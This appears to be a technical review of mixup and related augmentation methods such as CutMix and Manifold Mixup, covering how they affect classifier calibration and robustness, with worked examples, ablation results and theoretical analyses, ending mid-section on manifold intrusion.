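# Mixup and saliency-guided mixing as methods for robust and calibrated classifiers

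## How examples are mixed and how robustness and calibration are measured

Mixup is a method of training classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs such as photographs into a fixed set of classes. It blends two labelled examples, blends their labels in the same proportion, and trains on the result instead of the original examples. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *mixup* and tried it on images, speech and tables of numbers. Many variants followed, and Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than seventy in *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation*. Some paste a patch of one image into another. Others blend the features inside the network, or use a saliency map, which scores each image region by how much it matters to a classifier or stands out to the eye.

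Researchers claim that, besides improving accuracy, these methods make a classifier more robust to changes in its inputs and bring its stated confidence closer to how often it is right. The claims about robustness and confidence depend heavily on what the researchers measured.

### Ordinary training and its overconfidence

A neural-network classifier computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. A function named the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the largest of these is the model's confidence in its answer. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the network to make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

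R(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the network, xᵢ is an input and yᵢ is its "one-hot" label, which has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. The usual loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, which for a one-hot label is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

This loss keeps falling as confidence rises, even after the answer is already right. A correct answer at probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.105, and the same answer at 0.99 has a loss of 0.010. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used this to explain why large networks are overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, they argued, training can lower the loss further only by pushing the probabilities up. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of 32×32-pixel photographs in 100 classes, they found that late in training,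 test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on the test images rose, which meant the network's probabilities were getting worse even as it classified more images correctly.

### Mixup step by step

One step of mixup training starts with two random training examples, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and a mixing weight λ (lambda) between 0 and 1, drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution. The next step is to average the inputs and the labels with that same weight:

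x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂
ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

The network then makes a prediction for x̃, the loss compares that prediction with ỹ, and a gradient step adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss.

Suppose each input is two numbers, (0.8, 0.2) for a cat and (0.1, 0.9) for a dog, and λ is 0.7. The mixed input is (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) = (0.59, 0.41), and its label is 0.7 cat, 0.3 dog. If the network predicts 0.99 cat and 0.01 dog, the cross-entropy is 1.39. If it predicts 0.7 and 0.3, the loss is 0.61, the lowest possible for this label. Extreme confidence therefore gives a higher loss than a hedged prediction on a mixed example, whereas in ordinary training the loss always falls as confidence in the correct class rises.

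The setting α controls the strength of mixing. At α = 1, every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely. At α = 0.2, about two thirds of the weights fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, so most mixed images are one photograph with a faint trace of another. At α = 32, about two thirds fall between 0.44 and 0.56, and nearly every image is an even blend. As α approaches 0, mixup approaches ordinary training. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues got their gains with α between 0.1 and 0.4 and found that large values made the network underfit. They used α = 1 on the CIFAR datasets.

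The code mixes each batch with a shuffled copy of itself, which adds almost no computing time. Zhang and colleagues found no further gain from mixing three or more examples, and mixing only within a class did not reproduce the benefit. Ordinary mixup lowered the test error of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, from 5.6% to 4.2%. On ImageNet, it lowered the error of a 50-layer network from 23.6% to 22.1% with 200 passes through the data, but only from 23.5% to 23.3% with 90, so the gain depends considerably on training length.

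The theory behind the method is vicinal risk minimisation, which Chapelle and co-workers had proposed in 2000. The quantity one would like to minimise is the average loss over the true distribution of the data, and nobody knows that distribution. Ordinary training replaces it with n spikes, one at each training example. That leaves the network's behaviour between the spikes unconstrained, and a large enough network can reach a low loss simply by memorising. Vicinal risk minimisation spreads each spike over a neighbourhood, draws m "virtual" examples from the neighbourhoods, and minimises the average loss over those:

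R_ν(f) = (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(f(x̃ᵢ), ỹᵢ)

Adding a little random noise to an image and flipping it left to right both fit this scheme. The label stays the same, and a person has to know that the change is harmless. Mixup doesn't require this knowledge, because its neighbourhoods run along the straight lines from each example towards the others, and the label changes steadily along the way. Zhang and colleagues argue for the straight line because linear behaviour is about the simplest thing a network could do between two known points. This is still an assumption about the world. Cameras don't produce pixel averages of a cat and a dog, and the right label for such an image isn't obvious.

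### Pasting patches and mixing hidden features

Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, objected that mixup's images are unnatural and locally ambiguous, with two objects showing through each other at every point. CutMix keeps every pixel intact and takes it from one image or the other:

x̃ = M ⊙ x₁ + (1 − M) ⊙ x₂
ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

M is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the image, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The zeros form a rectangle where the second image replaces the first. For an image of width W and height H, the rectangle has width W√(1 − λ) and height H√(1 − λ), so its area is 1 − λ times that of the image. Its centre is chosen at random. With λ = 0.75 and a 32×32 image, the rectangle is 16×16 and covers 256 of the 1,024 pixels, so the label is 0.75 for the first class and 0.25 for the second. If the centre is at a corner, only an 8×8 piece fits inside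 the image, and the algorithm recalculates the label weights from the area actually pasted, giving 0.9375 and 0.0625.

The label rule affects accuracy. On CIFAR-100, Yun and colleagues measured 16.45% error without CutMix and 14.47% with it. When they gave the whole label to the image with the larger share, the error was 15.89%, and a fixed half-and-half label gave 15.17%. On ImageNet, with a 50-layer network, the errors were 23.68% for ordinary training, 22.58% for mixup and 21.40% for CutMix. They report each method's best result during training, which somewhat understates all the error rates. Under CutMix's rule, a patch of empty sky from a photograph of a dog still adds its full area to the label "dog", a weakness that saliency-guided methods try to address.

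*Manifold Mixup* (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) blends examples inside the network. A deep network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new set of numbers, called hidden features. At each training step, the method selects a layer at random from an allowed set and runs two batches of examples up to that layer. It then takes a weighted average of the two sets of hidden features, and of their labels, using a weight drawn from Beta(α, α). The blended features pass through the remaining layers, and the gradient step updates all the layers, including those before the blend. If the allowed set contains only the input, the method is ordinary mixup.

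The reason for mixing at hidden layers is that later layers encode higher-level properties of an image, so a point halfway between two sets of features is more likely to be meaningful than two overlaid images. Early results conflicted. Zhang and colleagues found that mixing at one fixed hidden layer was worse than mixing the inputs, with CIFAR-10 error of 4.24% for inputs, 4.44% for the earliest hidden layer and 5.95% for the fourth. Verma and colleagues chose a new layer for every batch and reported 2.95% error on the same dataset, compared with 3.82% for their own run of mixup and 4.83% for ordinary training.

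### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Formally, the probability of a correct answer, given confidence p, should equal p for every p. Calibration is different from accuracy. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a model that always predicted "cat" with confidence 0.1 would be perfectly calibrated but only 10% accurate.

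The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the test predictions into M bins by confidence, usually of equal width, and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. Sixty have confidence 0.9, and 80% of them are right; forty have confidence 0.6, and 65% of them are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Because the ECE uses absolute gaps, it does not show that the model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. *On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues, 2019) therefore added an "overconfidence error",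 which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy and also weights each gap by the confidence. In this example it is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.054.

Binning can hide calibration errors because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. If all 100 predictions in the example go into a single bin, average confidence is 0.78, accuracy is 0.74 and the ECE is 0.04, half its former value, although the model hasn't changed. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) gives the general result that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the apparent calibration error but not raise it.

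A finite test set also causes an error in the other direction. A perfectly calibrated model with ten predictions in its 0.8 bin will show an average gap of about 0.10 there by chance, which shrinks to about 0.01 with a thousand predictions. Narrow bins hold fewer predictions, so their estimates are noisier, and the ECE of the same model falls as the test set grows, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes. Predictions are also spread unevenly across bins. Most networks are very confident most of the time, so one or two of the usual 10 to 20 bins typically contribute most of the ECE, according to *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019).

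The number of bins affects the ECE more in some cases than in others. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the ECE of a language model on a question-answering test differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins, because the model stated only a few distinct confidence values. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) varied the number of bins from 20 to 50 for models that label the regions of an image, and found small changes for most methods and the same ranking each time. Bins with equal numbers of predictions reduce the bias, as *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains, but no estimator removes the difficulty entirely. For the squared version of the ECE, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that consistent estimation from a finite sample is impossible without assumptions about the data. Large drops in ECE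 are credible, but small differences between methods may not be, especially when two papers used different bins or test sets of different sizes.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) does not require bins. It is the cross-entropy loss on test data, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the true class, summed or averaged over the examples. In expectation, it reaches its minimum only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, so it reflects both accuracy and calibration. Accuracy and NLL do not always improve together. In Verma and colleagues' experiments with a wide 28-layer network on CIFAR-10, mixup cut the error from 3.99% to 2.92% but raised the NLL from 0.162 to 0.173. On CIFAR-100, mixup improved both measures for the same network.

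Temperature scaling is the standard fix for poor calibration, so any claim that mixup calibrates a model has to be judged against it. After training, one divides all the logits by a single number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. T is set to the value that gives the lowest NLL on held-out data. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give a confidence of 0.87; with T = 2 they become 2, 1 and 0, and the confidence drops to 0.67. The order of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues applied this to a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. Fitting T took a fraction of a second and lowered the network's ECE, measured with 15 bins, from 16.53% to 1.26%.

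Fitting a temperature on held-out data assumes that the held-out and test data come from the same distribution. When they don't, the fitted temperature may be wrong for the test data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier work in which both accuracy and calibration got worse under such a shift.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current-generation image models tend towards underconfidence on ImageNet, unlike the overconfident networks of 2017. One of them, ConvNeXt, reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.094, while a less accurate Vision Transformer (81.8%) had an ECE of 0.038. The direction of the error matters for mixup because training that lowers confidence improves calibration in an overconfident model but worsens it in an underconfident one.

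### Four kinds of robustness

Papers call a classifier "robust" when it performs well under any one of several quite different changes to the input, but good performance under one change is weak evidence of good performance under the others.

| Kind of change | What differs from the training data | Common test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Noise, blur, weather effects or compression on ordinary test images | CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C, ImageNet-C |
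| Natural shift | New photographs or drawings of the same classes, from other sources | ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A |
| Group or domain shift | The balance of subgroups, or the setting the images come from | Waterbirds and CelebA for groups; PACS and Camelyon17 for domains |
| Adversarial attack | A small change computed to cause an error | Ordinary CIFAR or ImageNet test images under FGSM, PGD or AutoAttack |

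Corruption is the easiest of these to study, since software can apply the same damage at several strengths to images whose labels are already known. Researchers can't set the strength of a natural shift in this way. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected by closely following the original ImageNet procedure, while ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions. A network can do well on one of these test sets and badly on the other.

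Group shift exposes classifiers that rely on shortcuts. In Waterbirds, most training images show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land, so a classifier can score well by using the background. Researchers therefore report accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, because average accuracy can be high even when accuracy on that group is low. Domain shift benchmarks test a model on a setting absent from training, such as slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17), or sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons (PACS).

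Adversarial attacks differ in that somebody is looking for the failure. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes how the loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Iterated attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD) take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient at each one, which makes them much stronger than single-step attacks. AutoAttack runs a fixed set of attacks. Verma and colleagues treat resistance to a single-step attack as evidence that the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, has moved away from the data in some directions, though full adversarial robustness requires it to move away in all of them.

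### The points in dispute

Zhang and colleagues argue that mixing makes predictions change gradually from one class to the next, and that this is better behavior between training examples than ordinary training produces. Critics reply that a mixed example can land on or near a real example with a different label, a problem called manifold intrusion, and that the network then learns the wrong label there. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that aim to avoid this by adjusting the mixing weight or reducing the influence of pairs of examples that are far apart.

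Published results on calibration conflict. Thulasidasan and colleagues report that mixup-trained networks are much better calibrated than ordinary ones and less overconfident on images from outside the training classes. Yun and colleagues report the opposite for such images. When they used confidence to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones, a test where guessing scores 50%, mixup lowered the score from 87.3% to 49.3%, while CutMix raised it to 94.4%. It is also unclear whether mixup-trained networks are still better calibrated than ordinary ones after temperature scaling is applied to both.

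Choosing the informative part of each image should give mixed examples whose labels fit their contents. Part of the dispute over saliency is whether this justifies the extra computation, since random patches may do nearly as well. Another open question is which shifts mixing helps with. A blend of two random photographs resembles some kinds of image damage more than others, and it is far from clear that mixing should help a classifier that recognises waterbirds by the water.

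## The case that mixing smooths decision boundaries

A classifier's prediction has to change from "cat" to "dog" somewhere on the straight line between a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog. The ordinary training loss is the same whether the prediction flips close to one of the photographs or passes through "ship" on the way. Mixup trains the prediction to change steadily along the line, with equal probability for the two classes at the midpoint.

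The best argument for the linear target is that it requires very few assumptions. Given only the two endpoints, there is no reason to put the boundary nearer to one of them, and the midpoint is as far as possible from both. Zhang and colleagues favour the straight line for its simplicity, and also expect it to reduce oscillations in the predictions away from the training examples and to give a smoother estimate of uncertainty. Label smoothing also discourages extreme confidence by giving every class a little probability, but it softens the labels equally for every input, whereas mixup softens them only as the input moves away from a real example.

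Because the argument doesn't depend on pixels, it should hold for other kinds of data. Zhang and colleagues tested mixup on six tabular datasets from the UCI repository. It matched or lowered the error on all six, and on Arrhythmia cut it from 56.6% to 46.3%. On one-second spoken commands, mixup with α = 0.2 cut the test error of the larger network, VGG-11, from 4.6% to 3.4%, but raised that of the small LeNet from 10.3% to 11.3%. This makes sense if linearity helps choose among solutions. A large network can fit the examples in many ways and has capacity left to meet the extra targets, while a small network that has to meet them fits the real examples less well. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained only on even blends, the limit of very large α. The error on real training images stayed very low on CIFAR-10 but rose considerably on ImageNet, and they conjectured that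 larger networks would be less affected.

### Behaviour between training images

Zhang and colleagues tested whether mixup changes how a network behaves between training examples. They trained two networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, one with mixup and one without, and evaluated both at the same points along lines joining random pairs of training images. They counted a prediction as a "miss" if it was neither of the pair's two classes. The mixup network had fewer misses. It also had smaller input gradients, so a tiny change to the pixels moved its output less.

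The miss count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the mixup network had trained on blends of this kind and the ordinary network had not. The mixup network should therefore miss less often even if the blends were unrelated to real photographs. The gradient norms are somewhat more informative, because they reflect sensitivity in every direction in pixel space, while mixup trains only along the lines between examples. But both measurements were taken at points between training images, and a smoother function there is useful only if it also helps on new images.

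### Which part of the recipe matters

Mixup changes inputs and labels together, so either change alone might account for the gain. Zhang and colleagues tested the two changes separately with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. They trained each variant at two strengths of weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, and took the median test error over the last ten passes through the data.

| Training method | Error (%), weight decay 0.0001 | Error (%), weight decay 0.0005 |
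|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.53 | 5.18 |
| Mixup | 4.24 | 4.68 |
| Mixup, partner drawn from the 200 nearest neighbours | 4.98 | 5.26 |
| Inputs mixed, whole label from the example with the larger share | 5.17 | 5.72 |
| Inputs mixed within one class | 5.23 | 5.55 |
| Label smoothing, best of three strengths | 5.25 | 5.02 |
| Inputs mixed, with label smoothing, best of four strengths | 4.98 | 5.06 |
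| Random noise added to inputs, weakest of three strengths | 5.53 | 5.04 |

At the lower weight decay, mixing only the inputs cuts the error from ordinary training's 5.53% to 5.17%, and mixing within one class cuts it to 5.23%. These small gains disappear when each method uses its better weight decay, because ordinary training reaches 5.18% with the stronger setting. Mixup's lead over ordinary training also shrinks, from 1.3 percentage points to 0.9, which is still 94 fewer mistakes on 10,000 test images. Many of the other differences amount to 20 images or fewer and could easily be chance.

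Mixing with near neighbours worked less well than mixing with random partners (4.98% error against 4.24%). If the benefit came from smoothing the function in a small region around each example, neighbours should have been good partners. Interpolating between distant examples evidently matters, even when the images have little in common.

The same researchers also tested mixup on wrong labels. They replaced 20%, 50% or 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and left the test labels unchanged. To fit a wrong label, a network has to make an exception for one image, and mixup makes this harder by blending the image with a different partner each time. With half the labels randomised, ordinary training ended with a test error of 44.6%, while mixup with α = 32, the best of four settings, ended with 12.7%. The ordinary network did worse because it had memorised nearly all the corrupted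 labels, disagreeing with only 0.64% of them. The mixup network disagreed with 85.7% of the corrupted labels but only 5.8% of the correct ones.

Part of that gap comes from when training stopped. The ordinary network's error fell to 18.8% before it began to memorise, and mixup's lowest was 11.3%, so stopping each at its lowest error would leave a gap of 7.5 points instead of 32. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, also prevented most of the memorising and ended at 15.5%. Combining it with mixup gave 10.9%. Mixup does help a network resist wrong labels, but early stopping and dropout provide much of the same benefit.

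### The mixup loss as a penalty on slopes

*How Does Mixup Help with Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) derives an approximate formula for what mixup adds to the ordinary loss. The derivation covers losses of the form ℓ = h(f(x)) − y·f(x), where f(x) is a single score. Cross-entropy for two classes labelled 0 and 1 has this form, with h(f) = log(1 + eᶠ).

The derivation begins by removing the mixed labels. Because the loss is linear in y, the loss for a mixed label is λ times the loss for y₁ plus 1 − λ times the loss for y₂. On average, this equals the loss from a lottery that keeps the whole label y₁ with probability λ and the whole label y₂ otherwise. Large values of λ are more common among the draws that keep y₁, so within those draws λ follows a Beta(α + 1, α) distribution. The draws that keep y₂ are their mirror image. The mixup loss is therefore the average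 of

ℓ(λxᵢ + (1 − λ)r, yᵢ)

over all training examples i, with r a random training input and λ drawn from Beta(α + 1, α). In other words, mixup is equivalent on average to training with unmixed labels on inputs that have moved part of the way towards a random training example, which amounts to shrinking each input towards the average one and adding noise.

This helps to explain the ablation. At α = 1, the label kept comes from the image with the smaller share in a quarter of the draws. When Zhang, Cisse and their co-workers mixed only the inputs, the label always came from the image with the larger share. This is the only difference between the two procedures in their average loss. The error was 4.24% with mixup and 5.17% when only the inputs were mixed.

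The rest is a Taylor expansion. The moved input is xᵢ + (1 − λ)(r − xᵢ), and expanding the loss to second order in 1 − λ gives

L_mix ≈ L_ordinary + R₁ + R₂ + R₃

R₁ = E[1 − λ] · (1/n) Σᵢ (h′(f(xᵢ)) − yᵢ) · ∇f(xᵢ)·(x̄ − xᵢ)
R₂ = ½ E[(1 − λ)²] · (1/n) Σᵢ h″(f(xᵢ)) · avg_r [∇f(xᵢ)·(r − xᵢ)]²
R₃ = ½ E[(1 − λ)²] · (1/n) Σᵢ (h′(f(xᵢ)) − yᵢ) · avg_r [(r − xᵢ)ᵀ ∇²f(xᵢ) (r − xᵢ)]

Here x̄ is the average training input, ∇f is the gradient of the score, ∇²f is its matrix of second derivatives, and avg_r averages over the training inputs. With cross-entropy, h′(f) is the predicted probability p of class 1, so h′ − y is the prediction error, and h″ is p(1 − p).

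R₁ multiplies the error at each example by the slope of the score towards the centre of the data. Suppose the network gives a class-1 example p = 0.8, so the error is −0.2, and following the slope from there to the average input would lower the score by 3. The product is 0.6, and a flatter slope would reduce it. R₁ can also be negative if the score rises towards the centre, so it is a penalty only when moving towards the centre makes the prediction less certain, which is usually the case.

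R₂ is never negative and penalises the squared slope towards every other training input. It does not penalise a steep slope in a direction in which the training data do not vary. Distant partners contribute most because the distance is squared, which fits the finding that random partners work better than near neighbours. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the predicted probability p is 0.5 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99, so R₂ acts mainly on examples with uncertain predictions.

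R₃ depends on the curvature of the network's score. For a class-1 example that the network scores too low, R₃ lowers the loss if the score bends upwards towards other examples, and for a class-0 example if it bends downwards. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the score of a network built from them is piecewise linear. Its second derivative is zero almost everywhere, and R₃ drops out.

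The strength of these terms depends only on α. Under Beta(α + 1, α), the average of 1 − λ is α/(2α + 1), and the average of its square is half of that. These averages are 1/3 and 1/6 at α = 1, and 0.143 and 0.071 at α = 0.2. Raising α from 0.2, a typical ImageNet setting, to the 1 used for CIFAR therefore makes every term 2.3 times as strong. The terms vanish as α approaches 0, and the averages never exceed 1/2 and 1/4, however large α becomes.

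Zhang, Deng and colleagues use the expansion to bound both the loss under small adversarial changes and the gap between training and test loss. For linear models, their bound on that gap grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of independent directions in the data and n is the number of training examples. The same technique gives √(d/n) for a general penalty on large parameters, where d is the full number of input dimensions. If CIFAR images varied in only 100 of their 3,072 dimensions, mixup's bound would be about 5.5 times smaller. This advantage disappears if the data vary in all d dimensions.

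### Where the expansion fails

The Taylor expansion in the formula of Zhang, Deng and colleagues is reliable when 1 − λ is near zero, because its remainder term shrinks only in that limit. Mixup also draws larger values of 1 − λ. At both α = 1 and α = 0.2, about 70% of the average of (1 − λ)² comes from draws in which the partner makes up more than half of the blend. R₂ and R₃ therefore get most of their weight from blends that are far from the original example.

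A small example shows how far the expansion can depart from the exact mixup loss. Take two training inputs, +1 in class 1 and −1 in class 0, with a linear score f(x) = θx and α = 1. For θ = 1, the exact loss is 0.440 and the expansion gives 0.436. For θ = 5, the exact loss is 0.293 and the expansion gives 0.046. The expansion keeps falling as θ grows because all its terms contain p(1 − p) or the prediction error, and both vanish as the network becomes certain. The exact loss reaches a minimum near θ = 3.5, where confidence on the two training inputs is 97%, and rises beyond it. Mixup therefore limits confidence in this example, which the expansion does not capture.

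Zhang, Deng and colleagues tested their approximation by training a logistic regression and a two-layer network on "two moons", a toy dataset of points in two interlocking crescents, once with the real mixup loss and once with the approximate one. The loss curves were close. This supports the approximation for small models on points in a plane, but only weakly for deep networks on photographs, where two random images are very far apart. In ReLU networks, all the curvature is in the kinks between the flat pieces, and a formula built from derivatives at the training examples contains no information about kinks farther along the line between two examples. The expansion is best used to describe the direction in which mixup pushes a network, because it is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

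### Well-separated classes

Oh and Yun (2023), in *Provable Benefit of Mixup for Finding Optimal Decision Boundaries*, avoid the problem by analysing the full mixup loss, but for a much simpler classifier. Their data come from two Gaussian clouds, one for each class, centred at μ and −μ. Both have covariance Σ/κ, where Σ gives their shape and a larger κ makes them tighter and so easier to separate. For such data, the best possible boundary is the flat surface through the origin perpendicular to Σ⁻¹μ. Oh and Yun ask how many examples a linear classifier needs before its boundary comes close to this one.

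For ordinary training, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with κ, so the best boundary is harder to find when the classes are easier to separate. Oh and Yun call this the curse of separability. When the clouds are tight and far apart, many boundaries classify every training example correctly, and almost no examples fall in the gap to show which is best. Gradient descent settles on the boundary with the widest margin, which is nearly perpendicular to μ whatever the shape of the clouds.

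Suppose μ = (1, 1) and the clouds have variances proportional to 2 and 0.5 along the two axes. The best direction is then (0.5, 2), which is 31 degrees away from μ. By the theorem, ordinary training below the exponential threshold will miss the best direction by more than 21 degrees with probability at least 99%.

With mixup, a number of examples proportional to κ² is enough. Doubling κ quadruples that number, but squares the number below which ordinary training fails. Mixup needs fewer examples partly because blends of examples from opposite classes land in the empty gap, near the boundary the classifier has to find. It also limits confidence. In ordinary training, the ideal parameters grow in proportion to κ, because higher confidence on well-separated data always lowers the loss. Under mixup they stay bounded, because a large score in either direction raises the loss on an even blend with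 a half-and-half label. Oh and Yun attribute the smaller number of examples to this difference in parameter size. They also prove that the average mixup loss is minimized exactly in the best direction, so mixing introduces no bias here.

The theorem's practical value is less certain than its mathematics. In the example with κ = 4, a boundary perpendicular to μ misclassifies about 0.6% of new points and the best boundary about 0.08%. The absolute loss of accuracy is small because the classes hardly overlap. A tilted boundary could reduce accuracy more if the test data moved towards it, though the theorem doesn't cover that case. The theorem also assumes more examples than dimensions, whereas deep learning usually has fewer. For linear models with far more parameters than examples, Chidambaram and co-workers found in 2021 that mixup and ordinary training can lead to the same classifier.

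Methods that paste patches, such as CutMix, do worse in this setting. Oh and Yun model them by taking each coordinate whole from one example or the other. The number of examples needed no longer grows with κ, but the classifier converges to the wrong boundary. As κ increases, the minimum of the loss approaches a direction that depends only on μ, whereas the best direction also depends on Σ. With μ = (1, 1), pasting one coordinate of a class-1 example onto a class-0 example gives a point near (1, −1), where neither class has any data. Such points constrain the boundary in every direction, so few examples suffice, but they also move it away from the optimum.

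This seems to conflict with the results on ImageNet, where CutMix had a lower error than mixup. Oh and Yun don't claim that their result applies to photographs. They speculate that the distortion may be small in photographs, or even useful if pasting combines helpful features that rarely occur in the same image. They also don't analyze the more elaborate masks that saliency-guided methods use.

### Rare features

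In *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023) argue that linearity may not be the main reason for mixup's success. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with different weights for the images and the labels. In one version, both weights were random numbers between 0.5 and 1, drawn independently. In another, the label weight was 1.5 minus the image weight, so an image with more weight had a label with less. A third version fixed the weights at 0.7 for the image and 0.8 for the label. All three versions kept most of mixup's advantage over ordinary training, and some did slightly better than standard mixup.

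No straight line between examples fits such labels, so the exact proportions can't be essential. But giving the whole label to one image in the ablation lost the benefit. The label apparently has to include both classes, with more weight on the one with the larger share, but the weights can be rough. Zou and colleagues ran this comparison without weight decay or the usual image cropping and flipping, which leaves more room for any method to help.

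One explanation for mixup's benefits concerns features that appear in few training examples. If most cows in a dataset are brown, a network may learn "brown cow" and fail on black ones. A mathematical model of this problem divides each image into patches. One patch holds a feature that identifies the class, usually a common feature but occasionally a rare one. Some patches hold faint copies of common features from either class, which can mislead the network, and the rest hold random noise. The network is small, with two layers, and is trained by gradient descent.

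Ordinary training learns the common features first, because nearly every example contributes to them. The rare examples still have a high loss, and the network lowers it by memorising the noise in each image instead of learning the rare feature, because the signal for the noise grows faster. In the model, rare features appear in a fraction of about n^(−3/4) of the n training examples, while the signal for memorising an image's noise grows at a relative rate of about n^(−1/2). For n = 10,000, that is roughly ten rare examples and, ignoring constants, a rate of 0.001 for the rare feature against 0.01 for the noise. The training error reaches zero, but the memorised noise is useless on a new image. The faint misleading patches then determine the prediction, and the network gets about half of the new rare examples wrong.

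When mixup blends a brown cow with a black cow, some patches of the blend contain both the common feature and the rare one, so a gradient step that strengthens the response to the common feature also strengthens the response to the rare one. Zou and colleagues prove that the rare feature then comes to outweigh the misleading patches, and that the test error falls almost to zero at some point in training. The proof relies on convenient assumptions, including features that don't overlap and an input dimension larger than the sixth power of the number of examples. In a simulation with 300 examples, a tenth of them rare, both methods learned the common features, but mixup learned the rare ones much better than ordinary training did.

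Since the coupling happens early, the theory predicts that switching mixup off partway through training preserves the benefit. Zou and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with four networks, this time with cropping, flipping and weight decay. All four reached higher test accuracy when mixup stopped three quarters of the way through than when it continued to the end, and the two simpler networks, LeNet and VGG16, gained the most. In a run with an 18-layer network and no other augmentation, the loss on the original training images dropped almost to zero soon after the mixing stopped, so the network had become highly confident on those images. Its test accuracy did not fall.

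That result is hard to reconcile with the view that mixup improves accuracy by making the final network's predictions change gradually between examples. These networks trained without that constraint for the last quarter of training and were more accurate as a result. Smoothness early in training may still have helped them learn features they would otherwise have missed. Zou and colleagues measured only accuracy, and a network that returns to fitting one-hot labels may well lose any improvement in calibration from mixup.

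## The case that mixing can misplace decision boundaries

Mixup can mislabel a blend because it uses only the labels of the two examples being mixed and ignores other training examples that lie between them. Changing the label steadily along the line between two examples is a neutral guess only if nothing else is known about that region. Suppose three training examples lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, with the labels A, B and A. An even blend of the outer two lands at 1, and mixup labels it A because both are A's, although the real example there is a B. If such blends are common enough, the network learns the wrong label for the real example.

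Mixup can blend two inputs into a valid input whose correct label differs from the mixed label. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018) named this problem manifold intrusion in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*. The manifold is the set of all valid inputs, such as every image that shows a digit, and each input in it has exactly one correct label. Blends outside the manifold have no correct label for the mixed label to conflict with. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an even blend of a 1 and a 5 can look much like an 8, but mixup labels it half 1 and half 5. Guo and colleagues argued that intrusion causes underfitting, because no function can fit both the real examples and the blends that conflict with them.

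They also expected intrusion to be less likely when the mixed pair comes from the same class. That holds if only A's lie between two A's, but in the three-point example a same-class pair causes the conflict.

### The classifier with the lowest mixup loss

Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-Style Training*, worked out when such conflicts change the answer. A continuous classifier can't change its prediction instantly from one point to the next, so they looked for the best single prediction for all blends that land within a small distance ε of a point x. It is the average label of those blends. When λ and 1 − λ are equally likely, as with a Beta(α, α) distribution, the probability of class i is

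hᵢ(x) = Nᵢ / Σ_q N_q, where Nᵢ = Pᵢᵢ + 2 Σ_{j≠i} Λᵢⱼ

Pᵢᵢ is the probability that a random draw blends two examples of class i and lands within ε of x. Λᵢⱼ covers the draws whose first example is from class i and whose second is from class j, each weighted by its λ. The factor of 2 accounts for the same pairs drawn in the opposite order.

The three-point dataset has nine ordered pairs, each with probability 1/9. Pairing the example at 1 with itself gives a point at 1 with label B, whatever the mixing weight λ. Two of the nine pairs combine the two outer examples, and their blends fall close to 1 only when λ is near one half. As α grows, λ concentrates near one half, so nearly all of these blends fall close to 1, and the optimal predicted probability of A at the real B example approaches 2/3.

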